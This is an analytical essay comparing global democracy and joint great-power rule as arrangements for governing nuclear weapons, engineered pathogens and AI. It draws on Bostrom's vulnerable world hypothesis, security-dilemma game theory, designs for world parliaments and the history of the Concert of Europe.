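# Global democracy or joint rule by the great powers: two routes to governing catastrophic technologies

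## Why dangerous technologies raise the question of world order

Global democracy and great-power condominium are two ways to govern technologies that could kill or disempower much of humanity. Under global democracy, the world's people, and not only their governments, would share control over binding global decisions. Under a condominium, a few major powers would rule jointly, restraining one another and imposing agreed rules on everyone else. Both have been proposed because nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm across every border, and no existing authority can stop every state or group from misusing them.

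In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) names four inventions that need planet-level solutions: fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the making of new life forms from scratch) and AI. His scale of possible harm runs from the loss of one city to the death of all life on Earth. He thinks synthetic biology and AI could cause human extinction but probably not the death of all life. Bess argues that attempts to control such technologies keep failing because each competitor expects to be at the mercy of whoever develops them first.

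### Anarchy and the logic of the race

Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that governments often bind themselves to agreements that benefit all sides, even though there is no sovereign to enforce them.

Under anarchy, no higher authority guarantees that states will keep their agreements. A citizen can call the police on a burglar, but a state whose treaty partner cheats has only its own strength and any allies willing to help. So states arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. In an essay on arms control, Jervis concludes that nothing short of world government can eliminate the possibility of war. For most purposes, people can live without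 a guarantee. If a state breaks a trade agreement, the injured side loses money and can retaliate the next year. But a country attacked with a weapon that can destroy it in one use may not survive to retaliate.

Restraint over such a weapon is a collective action problem. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes this as a situation in which several actors would all gain from removing a danger, but each would rather leave the burden to someone else, so nobody acts. In a simple example, two states, A and B, can each build a new weapon. The figures show each state's yearly gain, with A's first.

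| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build, so both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But if B holds back, A gets 5 by building and only 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore builds whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

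Restraint can fail even when both governments would prefer it. If the reward for building alone falls from 5 to 2, mutual restraint becomes each state's first choice, but A should still hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the weapon is deadlier, so that a state caught without it loses 10 instead of gaining nothing, A has to be about 92 per cent sure of B. Jervis similarly argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive a surprise attack can wait and see. He was writing about armies, navies and nuclear missiles. Extending his argument to AI or pathogens is an inference, though the same arithmetic applies to any technology with payoffs of this shape.

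Governments have reasoned this way in writing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared the outcomes of a railway-building contest with Russia near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building but did not list the case in which neither side built.

Cheating becomes less attractive when it can be detected and punished. Suppose the two states in the table face the same choice every year, with no known last year. If B detects A's breach after twelve months and responds by building too, A earns 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. That comes to 7 over three years, compared with 9 for keeping the agreement. If the breach stays hidden for three years, A has earned 15 rather than 9 by the time B finds out, and keeping the agreement would not catch up until the sixth year. Slow detection can therefore make a threat of retaliation ineffective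 when it would otherwise be enough to deter cheating.

An outside enforcer can do better, because it can make cheating unprofitable even in a single round. If it takes 3 from any state that builds, building alone yields 2 instead of 5 and building alongside the other yields minus 2, so holding back is the better choice in both cases. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter building. The enforcer could be a world parliament with inspectors or a handful of powers acting together, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which it should be.

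Retaliation does not work if a successful first strike has left the victim unable to respond. Jervis notes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other government will not turn aggressive later. He still thinks inspection is worth having because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of coming dangers. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side risks little at every step.

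### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the worry from known weapons to inventions that nobody has made yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. None drawn so far has been black. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Both world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than half that share of the population.

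The default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably intercept every individual or small group preparing an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

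Anarchy usually describes only relations between states, but Bostrom's term also covers what states fail to control within their borders, and it allows for degrees of anarchy. He then classifies the ways a technology could prove fatal under these conditions.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance where a state refuses to police |
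| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker nearly unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would accept by mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that less cautious actors do not rush in |

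Bostrom discusses AI under Type 2a. In a race to build machine superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Biology can fall under Type 1. Bostrom argues that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release. If the same team could make only one small nuclear bomb in that time, most cities would probably survive.

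Bostrom considers two responses that would leave policing and world order largely unchanged, and finds both weak. He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing particular dangerous lines of work makes sense. Changing people's motives would work only if it reached nearly everyone. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The two remedies left are changes to policing and to world order.

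The strong form of preventive policing he has in mind means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. His deliberately Orwellian example is a tag with cameras and microphones worn around every neck. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Such policing does little about Type 2a, since governments in perfect control of their citizens can still attack one another. He proposes to address that with strong global governance, the capacity to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to defect. A pathogen that one person could release would require both remedies, because a single state that declined to police its population would expose all the others.

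Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies. The record he cites can be read either way. One estimate based on near misses put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent, but the security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low. Governments also phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol, without a world authority over them. The more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the more reason it gives for stronger governance, but nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood.

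### Three tasks for any governing arrangement

To deal with both the race between A and B and the spread of weapons that are easy to make, any governing arrangement must restrain the leading holders of a technology, stop the technology from spreading to others, and keep doing both for decades.

The world largely failed to restrain the leading nuclear states during the Cold War, but it has done much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The global stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, while Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states and no non-state group believed ever to have held a bomb. He credits treaties and anti-proliferation work for part of this, but luck also helped, since a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Other technologies may not require anything so hard to obtain. In biology, he notes, the main security concern is shifting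 from samples of microbes to information and technique, which spread more easily. This suggests that AI would also be hard to contain, since software is easy to copy.

It is easy to underrate the need for governance of dangerous technologies to last for decades. Some dangers end once a defence is developed, but where no defence is possible the world stays vulnerable permanently. The novelist Martin Amis, quoted in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, complained that nuclear deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan". Jervis observes that even leaders who sincerely favour the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it.

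### Who has a say, and how much power the centre holds

A world state and a concert of powers are also relevant, alongside global democracy and condominium. A world state is a single authority, democratic or not, with final power over all territory. The idea revived after 1945 amid fear of the atomic bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) lists the legal scholar Richard Falk's minimum requirements for a world government: binding settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. A concert of powers is the loosest arrangement, in which the great powers consult regularly but have no joint command.

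Two questions separate these forms: how many people have a say, and how much power the centre holds.

| Arrangement | Who has a say | Power at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Present anarchy | Each government, over its own territory | None that is final |
| Concert of powers | A few governments | Low |
| Great-power condominium | A few governments | High, above all over outsiders |
| Global democracy | The world's people | Anything from a few narrow powers to those of a state |
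| World state | Anyone from a single ruler to everybody | Final |

The categories overlap. A democratic world state is also a global democracy, and a condominium that permanently merged its armed forces would be close to an undemocratic world state. Concerts also vary in how centralised they are. Jervis recounts that after the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, which was vulnerable, wanted the powers to regulate most disputes, while Britain, protected by the sea, preferred a less centralised system.

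Third states are states outside the ruling group that are expected to follow its rules. States were in this position long before the technologies at issue existed. According to a summary quoted by Jervis, the Austrian statesman Metternich, who feared revolution, held that a false step in one state's internal affairs could disturb its neighbours, and that great powers therefore had a duty to supervise smaller ones. Bostrom's argument about a state that refuses to monitor its citizens for engineered pathogens has much the same form, but with a far stronger claim of harm to the neighbours. His argument would apply even to a well-run country whose constitution protects privacy.

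### The tests

An arrangement is feasible if, once in place, it could perform the three tasks given how states behave. Its conditions of emergence are the events and choices needed to create it. The two need separate treatment because an arrangement can be stable and still out of reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau thought this of an eighteenth-century plan for a federation of European rulers. He wrote that the federation would last forever if it existed for one day, but that only a revolution could establish it, and the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

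Legitimacy can be normative, meaning that an institution has a right to rule, or sociological, meaning that the people it rules believe it has that right. A fair world assembly could have the right to rule without being accepted, while a group of victorious powers might be accepted for a time despite a poor claim to rule. An institution can also be effective without either kind of legitimacy. Bostrom grants that his hypothesis would be satisfied by one dominant superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, even if some of the means used were not fully legitimate. A further test is how dangerous the institution itself would be, including the old fear of world tyranny, since a body strong enough to enforce restraint on others is also strong enough to abuse them.

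## The case for global democracy

Supporters of global democracy accept that some decisions have to bind the whole world, and they believe the people bound by those decisions should be able to choose and remove the decision-makers. In *Global democracy*, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö writes that problems of war, justice and the environment "cannot be solved within nation states". In *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, the political theorists Archibugi and Held want citizens to take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from the governments of their own states".

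Most of these writers did not start from catastrophic technology. Archibugi and Held mainly discuss human rights, the environment and international courts. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi comes closer in *The Universal Republic* (2024), which lists nuclear warheads and engineered pandemics among the dangers that a democratic world state would have to meet. His synopsis of the book, *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (2025), adds AI.

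### Everyone at risk should have a say

The main moral argument for global democracy is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) note in *Can there be a global demos?* that King Edward I of England cited a similar maxim, that what touches all must be approved by all, when he summoned the bishops to Parliament in 1295.

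In *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, Archibugi (2004) applies the case for global democracy to the nuclear tests that France carried out at Mururoa in the South Pacific in the mid-1990s. An elected government followed proper procedures in deciding to hold the tests. The French public received whatever security they provided, while people in the South Pacific bore the risk of radiation. Archibugi suspects that the French would have reacted differently to tests near Paris.

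Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country with 1 per cent of the world's people allows a pathogen experiment that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million. That averages 2,000 deaths a year. If the pandemic strikes all countries alike, 20 of those deaths fall at home and 1,980 abroad. A government that answers only to its own voters has reason to weigh the experiment's benefits against only the 20 deaths at home. Fair elections in every country would not change that, which is why Archibugi thinks global democracy requires more than democracy within each state.

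Mururoa is in French Polynesia, whose people are French citizens, so some of those most exposed to the nuclear tests there did have a vote in the state that ran them, but they were far too few to change the outcome. Giving everyone affected an equal vote does little for a small group that bears most of the harm, and Archibugi accepts that democratic theory has to consider how strongly a decision affects each person. This is less of a problem for a technology that could kill people anywhere, because people are more equally exposed to it.

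List and Koenig-Archibugi point out that we can close the gap between those who decide and those affected either by widening the group that decides or by reducing the effects on outsiders, for instance by limiting economic ties between countries. Reducing the effects often makes sense for trade, but it offers much less against an engineered pathogen, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an outbreak will stay inside one country. The same is probably true of an AI system that its developers can't control, though that is an inference from an argument about matters such as climate change and infectious disease.

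These arguments do not determine what form people's say should take. According to Archibugi and Held, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his colleagues think a directly elected world parliament is unnecessary and would settle for more accountable international organisations, governments that obey the law and a larger number of democratic countries. The principle also covers only decisions with worldwide effects. It gives Peruvians no say over Norwegian schools, for example, so the main designs for global democracy leave most decisions to national and local governments.

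### Three designs

Cosmopolitan democracy, Archibugi and Held's design, has no single state at the top. Archibugi describes five levels of government: local, state, interstate, regional and global. Each has its own tasks, and none simply outranks the others. Citizens would vote at several levels, including for a world parliament, and courts would settle disputes over which level is responsible for what.

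Archibugi and Held are sceptical of giving coercive powers to bodies above the state. They would rather strengthen the International Court of Justice, which can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its authority. They wanted to make that authority compulsory for all states, 66 of which had accepted it in advance at the time of writing. They argue that a ruling naming the lawbreaker would have an important effect even without police to enforce it. They also point to non-violent sanctions, such as the trade retaliation that the World Trade Organization can authorise.

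France's earlier tests in the Pacific suggest how this might work. Australia and New Zealand took France to the Court, which in 1973 called on it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France kept testing above ground into 1974, then moved its tests underground. Outside pressure probably contributed to the move, but it did not end the tests, and complying a year late would not help against a weapon that needs only one release.

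Koenig-Archibugi's "universal republic" would be a federal world state that could make binding rules on an important range of issues, enforce them with its own coercive power when necessary, and raise taxes. Its citizens would elect its leading officials directly. Most decisions would stay with national and local governments, and a constitution would stop the centre from taking over their powers unilaterally. The republic need not include everyone from the start, but it would have to admit any population that wished to join and chose its representatives in free and fair elections. It would also need enough resources to protect its citizens from outsiders.

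Supporters of a world state disagree about how much power lower levels of government should keep. In his 2008 book, Tännsjö defends a sovereign world government that answers to an elected world parliament, and argues that sharing sovereignty between levels would not be effective. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), however, he considers global despotism as a last resort. The political scientist Luis Cabrera, who argued for a world state in a 2004 book, gives more weight to regional organisations such as the European Union. *Does the World Need a Government?* (Crawford 2025) summarises a London conference at which Cabrera argued that the world already has more government above the state than most people realise, but still not enough.

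The third design is a UN parliamentary assembly. Some proposals have voters elect it directly, while others draw on the non-governmental organisations that already take part in UN work. National parliaments could also send members. Archibugi and Held expect it to have no effective powers in the short or medium term, but they think it could still bring neglected problems to public attention and speak for people whom no government represents, such as refugees and those living under dictatorships. Andreas Bummel of the campaign group Democracy Without Borders told the London conference about a draft Second UN Charter, published in 2024, that would set such an assembly beside the General Assembly.

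Supporters hope that a world assembly would gain power over time, as the European Parliament did. The Parliament began in 1952 as a meeting of national legislators with little power. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and today it can amend or reject most EU laws. A world assembly might first win the right to question weapons inspectors, then to approve their budget, and eventually to vote on the rules they enforce.

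| Design | Who votes | What the central body may decide | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan democracy | Citizens, at several levels | Global matters that lower levels cannot settle | Mostly states, under pressure from courts, public opinion and non-violent sanctions |
| Federal world state | All adult citizens | Whatever the constitution assigns to it, by binding law | Its own courts and officers, alongside national ones |
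| UN parliamentary assembly | Citizens directly, or national parliaments on their behalf | At first nothing binding; later perhaps budgets and rules | At first nobody; later the UN or its member states |

The political theorist Eva Erman, also at the London conference, took a position between the first two. She argued that global democracy needs "sufficient stateness", by which she meant lawmaking bodies above the state and perhaps courts, but not necessarily an executive.

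### One law, from vote to penalty

The federal design has the fullest answer on enforcement. At the London conference, John Vlasto of the World Federalist Movement gave the end of London's smogs as a domestic precedent. The Clean Air Acts of 1956 and 1968 got rid of the smogs by strictly limiting the burning of coal, which was possible only because a government existed that could pass and enforce such laws. However, coal smoke is much easier to detect than a hidden laboratory.

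Suppose the universal republic wants a law to control machines that print long strands of DNA, which a skilled group could use to build a virus. Koenig-Archibugi does not describe such a law, so this example applies his definition to an invented case.

The parliament can act only if the constitution makes engineered pathogens a responsibility of the central government, and a country that thinks it doesn't can go to court. If the parliament has the power, its members debate a bill requiring anyone who owns such a machine to have a licence and check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. Because the parliament deals with many subjects, it can also strike bargains across them. It might, for example, pay for vaccine factories in countries whose young biotechnology firms the bill would hurt. Koenig-Archibugi sees this as an advantage over separate global bodies, which would deal with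 each issue in isolation, as Democracy Without Borders' *Book review* of *The Universal Republic* explains.

Once the law passes, it binds the laboratory as well as the government of the country it is in. National regulators would probably do the routine work, while federal inspectors made surprise visits and audited the regulators. Tax revenue would pay for the federal inspections, so a government could not stop them by withholding its yearly contribution.

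As in the contest between states A and B, fines have to be large enough to deter cheating even though inspectors miss some cheats. Fines do nothing to stop a group that wants to cause a pandemic, so the law also has to track every sale and have unlicensed machines seized before anyone uses them.

The hardest case is a national government that turns the inspectors away. At present, other states could choose whether to respond, since, as Koenig-Archibugi observes, taking part in enforcement is essentially voluntary. In the universal republic, a court would order the government to open the laboratory. If it still refused, the republic could withhold federal money and, in the end, send officers to force entry. That might work against a small country, but it could mean civil war if the member had a large army and nuclear weapons of its own. Kant seems to have seen the problem, since he remarked,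 in a fragment that Koenig-Archibugi quotes, that no single state in a world republic would have enough forces to fight it.

A group of great powers could use the same licences, inspectors and fines. Under global democracy, however, the laboratory's owner, its neighbours and the people who would die in an outbreak all help elect the parliament that writes the law, and can vote it out if the inspectors abuse their powers.

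### Dividing the seats

How much a citizen's vote counts depends on how many seats each country gets. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote. Archibugi calculated in 2004 that states with 5 per cent of the world's people could form a majority in the Assembly. Voting weighted by population would instead have given a stable majority to six states: China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia.

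A common compromise gives each country seats in proportion to the square root of its population, so that a country with 100 times as many people gets 10 times as many seats. For example, an assembly might have 400 members from five countries. The populations in the table are UN estimates for 2025, in millions.

| Country | Population | Equal seats | Seats by population | Seats by square root | People per member under square root |
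|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 80 | 311 | 224 | 6.5 million |
| United States | 347 | 80 | 74 | 109 | 3.2 million |
| France | 67 | 80 | 14 | 48 | 1.4 million |
| New Zealand | 5.3 | 80 | 1 | 13 | 410,000 |
| Fiji | 0.93 | 80 | 0 | 6 | 155,000 |

The square roots of the five populations are about 38.3, 18.6, 8.2, 2.3 and 1.0, which add up to 68.3 before rounding. India's share is therefore 38.3 divided by 68.3, or 56 per cent, which comes to 224 seats.

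India gets 87 fewer seats when they are allocated by the square root of population instead of by population. The United States gains 35, France 34, New Zealand 12 and Fiji 6. Fiji now has a voice, but a Fijian's vote counts for about 40 times as much as an Indian's. India keeps its majority only because the example has so few countries. In a parliament for the whole world, it would have about 18 per cent of the seats under a population rule and much less under the square root rule.

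The geneticist Lionel Penrose published a mathematical argument in 1946 for weighting countries' votes by the square root of their population. The chance that one person's ballot decides a national vote is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. If each country then casts all its votes as a block, square-root weights give people in large and small countries about the same influence over the result. The argument no longer holds when members from the same country vote against one another, as they do in the European Parliament. Population is then the more natural basis for allocating seats, and extra seats for small countries have to be justified as protection for minorities.

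That protection is modest. If this assembly had voted on the French tests, with India and the United States abstaining, France would have beaten New Zealand and Fiji by 14 to 1 under the population rule and by 48 to 19 under the square root rule. Only equal seats would have reversed the result, by 160 to 80. But equal seats would also let France, New Zealand and Fiji, with less than 4 per cent of the people, outvote India and the United States. Many federations require laws to pass two chambers, one based on population and one on states. This guards against both kinds of majority, but it also makes laws easier to block, and blocking a limit on a dangerous technology leaves everyone exposed to it.

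No formula settles how the assembly should treat countries without free elections. Koenig-Archibugi's republic would admit only populations that chose their representatives freely. That would currently exclude China, which has nuclear weapons and some of the strongest AI developers. Admitting delegates picked by the Chinese government would bring China under the rules but make a large part of the assembly undemocratic.

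### Robert Dahl's doubt

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the project of global democracy was mistaken. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), a chapter in a volume edited by Ian Shapiro and Casiano Hacker-Cordón, he concluded that "an international organization is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He saw such bodies as systems of bargaining among officials. He argued that citizens already struggle to control their own government's foreign policy and would have even less control over a more distant organisation.

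Global democracy is plausible at the scale of the world's population. A world parliament of 1,000 members would have one for every 8.2 million people, compared with one for about 107,000 in the British House of Commons. But the lower house of India's parliament has 543 elected members, or one for every 2.7 million people, and India has held national elections since the 1950s. Going from India's ratio to the world parliament's would be a large but not absurd step, since each member would represent about three times as many people.

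Archibugi accepts the difficulties Dahl raises but rejects his conclusion. He argues that democracy has changed its form before to work on a larger scale. The founders of the United States planned a system of elected representatives for an area larger than any earlier democracy, and they avoided the word "democracy" because people took it to mean government by citizens meeting in person. He also prefers to judge a political system by how democratic it is and whether it is becoming more or less so, instead of classing it as democratic or not. On that view, ending the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would count as progress even if the UN stayed well short of national standards of democracy.

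Dahl's argument applies most strongly to organisations whose members are governments, so it is a stronger objection to an advisory UN assembly than to the universal republic, where citizens would elect the lawmakers. Koenig-Archibugi takes his test of a democratic state from Dahl: competitive and frequent elections, freedom of expression, freedom to form organisations, and access to independent sources of information. Dahl's doubt still has force, however, because a world state could pass that test on paper and be so remote that few voters could follow what it did.

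### Is there a people to govern?

A related objection is that the world has no demos, no body of people entitled and able to decide together. People accept losing a vote more easily when the winners are in some sense their own people. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom List and Koenig-Archibugi quote, holds that people exposed to the same forces form a community only if they care about one another's fate. On this view, people in Fiji and France could face the same danger without forming a public that could decide what to do about it.

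List and Koenig-Archibugi reply that the objection treats two questions as one: who ought to belong to a demos, and whether those people could act together. Because issues of global reach affect everyone, they think there is good reason to consider all of humanity a candidate. They define a demos as a group that could in principle organise itself democratically and act as a state does, forming preferences and carrying them out. The group does not need a shared culture or an existing state-like body. In their judgement, the population of Iraq was too divided to qualify just after the 2003 invasion, while Europeans are closer to qualifying now than they were a century ago.

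In practice they require that the group's majority preferences be coherent and that its members see the issue similarly enough to accept and carry out a common decision. They illustrate incoherence with climate policy, but the point also applies to a dangerous technology. Suppose the world's voters can ban it, license it or leave it unrestricted.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
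|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ban | Licence | No limit |
| 25% | Licence | No limit | Ban |
| 35% | No limit | Licence | Ban |

Licensing beats a ban by 60 to 40 and no limit by 65 to 35, although only a quarter of voters rank it first. The voters disagree about which option is best, but they all see the question as one of strictness, with licensing in the middle, and none of them ranks it last. List and Koenig-Archibugi call this kind of shared understanding "meta-agreement" and think it matters more for a working demos than agreement on the answer.

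Now suppose the last group comes to believe that licences will always go to rich countries. It still wants no limit most of all, but it now ranks a ban above licensing because it would rather see everybody banned than a few privileged. A ban now beats licensing by 75 to 25, licensing beats no limit by 65 to 35, and no limit beats a ban by 60 to 40, so whichever option the parliament picks, a majority prefers another. Suspicion that the rules are unfair has been enough to leave the majority without a coherent view, even though no voter's first choice has changed.

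A coherent majority is not enough either. List and Koenig-Archibugi imagine that one of three opposed groups grows until it has more than half the world's people. Majority preferences would then be consistent, because they would be that group's preferences, but the world would be as divided as before and joint action might be no easier. A federal state could reduce the strain by leaving most matters to its member countries. A commentary published by the Carnegie Council suggests Belgium and Switzerland, where several peoples share one state, as possible models.

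The reply is a good answer to the claim that a global demos is impossible. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini reaches a similar conclusion after examining four versions of the objection, each with a different idea of what a demos is. Whether humanity would pass List and Koenig-Archibugi's test today is uncertain. They report surprisingly little evidence of circular majorities in real preferences, but as far as they knew, nobody had looked for them across national borders. A poll that asked people only for their favourite policy would not find them, because the two sets of voters in the example would give identical answers. Researchers would have to ask people in many countries to rank the options.

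## The case for joint rule by the great powers

Joint rule by the great powers would need the agreement of only a few governments, which already hold most of the dangerous weapons, while a world parliament would need acceptance in nearly 200 countries. Few writers defend full joint rule, so the best case for it draws on the theory of what great powers do, the history of nineteenth-century Europe and recent proposals for more limited arrangements. Most of this material is about war in general or nuclear weapons.

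### Hedley Bull on what great powers are for

Hedley Bull gave the best-known account of the great powers' role in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states form a society with shared rules even without a government above them, and that the great powers are among the institutions that hold this society together. As Morris explains in *How Great is Britain?* (2011), a great power in Bull's sense needs military strength, but other states must also recognise it as having special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must see it the same way.

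Bull lists six things great powers do for international order. In their dealings with one another, they preserve the general balance of power, control crises and limit wars. They also use their strength over other states in three ways. A great power can dominate its own neighbourhood, agree with its rivals to respect one another's spheres of influence, or join them in a concert or condominium that pursues common policies everywhere. Spheres of influence would do little against pathogens or AI, neither of which Bull had in mind, because a careless laboratory in one power's sphere would endanger people in all the others.

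Bull also thought that inequality between states makes order easier to keep. If all states were as equal in power as they are in law, few disputes would be settled, because no state could be made to give way. As things are, an agreement among the strongest states can settle a matter even if many weaker ones dislike it. Supporters of global democracy see this as the main fault of world politics, while Bull thought it was useful. But he added that great powers can manage the system only while enough other states accept that role.

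The UN Charter contains a bargain of this kind. In *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, Bisley (2012) describes how the Charter's drafters gave the strongest states special rights, including the Security Council veto, in return for keeping the peace. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, a group of states led by Australia's foreign minister tried to limit the veto and failed. Bisley doubts that the bargain can still work because, he argues, the political and social conditions that once let great powers manage world order disappeared more than a century ago. That makes nineteenth-century Europe the natural place to look for evidence that such a bargain ever worked.

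### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, the main victors over Napoleon, began managing Europe's affairs together at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815. According to *The Concert of Europe* (Müller, 2019), they soon saw that an isolated and resentful France would be a permanent threat, so they admitted it to the group in 1818. The powers wanted to avoid war among themselves and to stop smaller states from starting one. Revolution in a small country was dangerous because rival powers might each intervene to gain influence there and then fight one another.

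When a crisis arose, the powers consulted, usually through a conference of ambassadors or ministers. They treated one another as equals, and they were not supposed to intervene alone or gain territory by intervening. No member had a veto. A member that disliked a plan could stand aside and let the others go ahead, as Britain did when Austria set out to crush a liberal revolt in Naples in 1820. Haass and Kupchan (2021) note in *The New Concert of Powers* that Britain first wanted assurances that Austria was not seeking territory.

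A smaller state that broke the rules faced joint protests, then imposed mediation, then warships off its coast and, in extreme cases, invasion. But the system sometimes worked in a small state's favour. Prussia and Switzerland, for example, quarrelled over Neuchâtel, which was under the Prussian king but wanted to be Swiss. France and Britain mediated a settlement that gave Switzerland the canton and the king some largely symbolic concessions.

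The smaller states had little say in any of this. Alexander Astrov, in E-International Relations, quotes the advice of Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, that the great powers should show them respect and keep control "without openly assuming authority to their exclusion".

How much peace the Concert deserves credit for depends partly on when one thinks it ended. Müller counts two long periods without a war between great powers, from 1815 to 1854 and from 1871 to 1914, and says that between those periods the Concert at least kept wars from spreading across the continent. The foreign policy analyst Nicu Popescu, in Al Majalla's *The Case Against a New Concert of Powers*, counts only the 38 years before the Crimean War. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for longer, yet nobody wants to return to the Cold War. The Concert's members met most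 often between 1849 and 1869, so it was still active during its worst failures.

Neither count proves that the Concert caused the peace. Europe was exhausted after the Napoleonic Wars, and Cliffe (2021) observes in *Why we need a new global concert of powers* that the European powers could expand in distant colonies instead of at one another's expense. Cases like Neuchâtel are better evidence because a great power gave up something it wanted after others intervened.

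The Concert broke down in stages. The revolutions of 1848 strengthened nationalism, and Britain and France went to war with Russia over its expansion against the Ottoman Empire. Prussia then fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the Concert could not stop it from uniting Germany by force. Conferences resumed after 1871 and settled disputes over the Balkans and colonies, but the members never found a way to control their arms race. Müller recounts that Russia, which was behind in technology, suggested limits, and that Britain in particular resisted them because it wanted to act freely overseas. New weapons arrived so quickly that each state again feared falling behind, which contributed to the collapse of 1914.

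That failure weakens the Concert as a model for governing dangerous technology. The Concert's successes were mostly about territory, which changes hands slowly and in plain view. Weapons were the one subject on which the leading power expected to gain more by competing than by agreeing, and a country with a clear lead in AI could reason the same way.

Popescu adds that the Concert worked only because its members might really go to war against one that misbehaved. That threat is much less credible among nuclear powers. A modern condominium would need other means of pressure, and its supporters can most plausibly offer small numbers and control over supplies.

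### Why small numbers help

In a group of *n* states, each has *n* − 1 others to deal with. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Two states form one pair to reconcile, six form 15, and the 193 members of the UN form 18,528.

If each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a particular limit on a weapon, the chance that they all accept it also falls quickly as the number of governments grows.

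| Members | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 15 | 74% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% |
| 193 | 18,528 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Many governments follow an ally or a regional bloc rather than deciding independently, and most treaties can take effect without every country. But a treaty against a weapon that needs only one user to cause a catastrophe is worth much less if some countries stay out. Although a small starting group would still face holdouts, the most influential powers could agree first and then deal with the holdouts together.

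Large states also have more reason to pay for inspections. If a worldwide inspection system cost $10 billion a year and prevented an average of $100 billion a year in damage, a power that would suffer a quarter of the damage would gain $25 billion, so it would benefit even if it paid the full cost. A country that would suffer half a per cent of the damage would gain only $500 million, and would probably wait for someone else to pay. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

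A group can also be too small. In an exchange with Haass and Kupchan that Al Majalla reprinted, Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford prefer the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. They say that in a group of six, India and Japan would struggle to settle quarrels among China, Russia, the United States and Europe, whereas a group of 20 has more potential mediators. Haass and Kupchan answer that a group of 20 is more unwieldy than a group of six, and that governments already use small groups for the hardest security talks.

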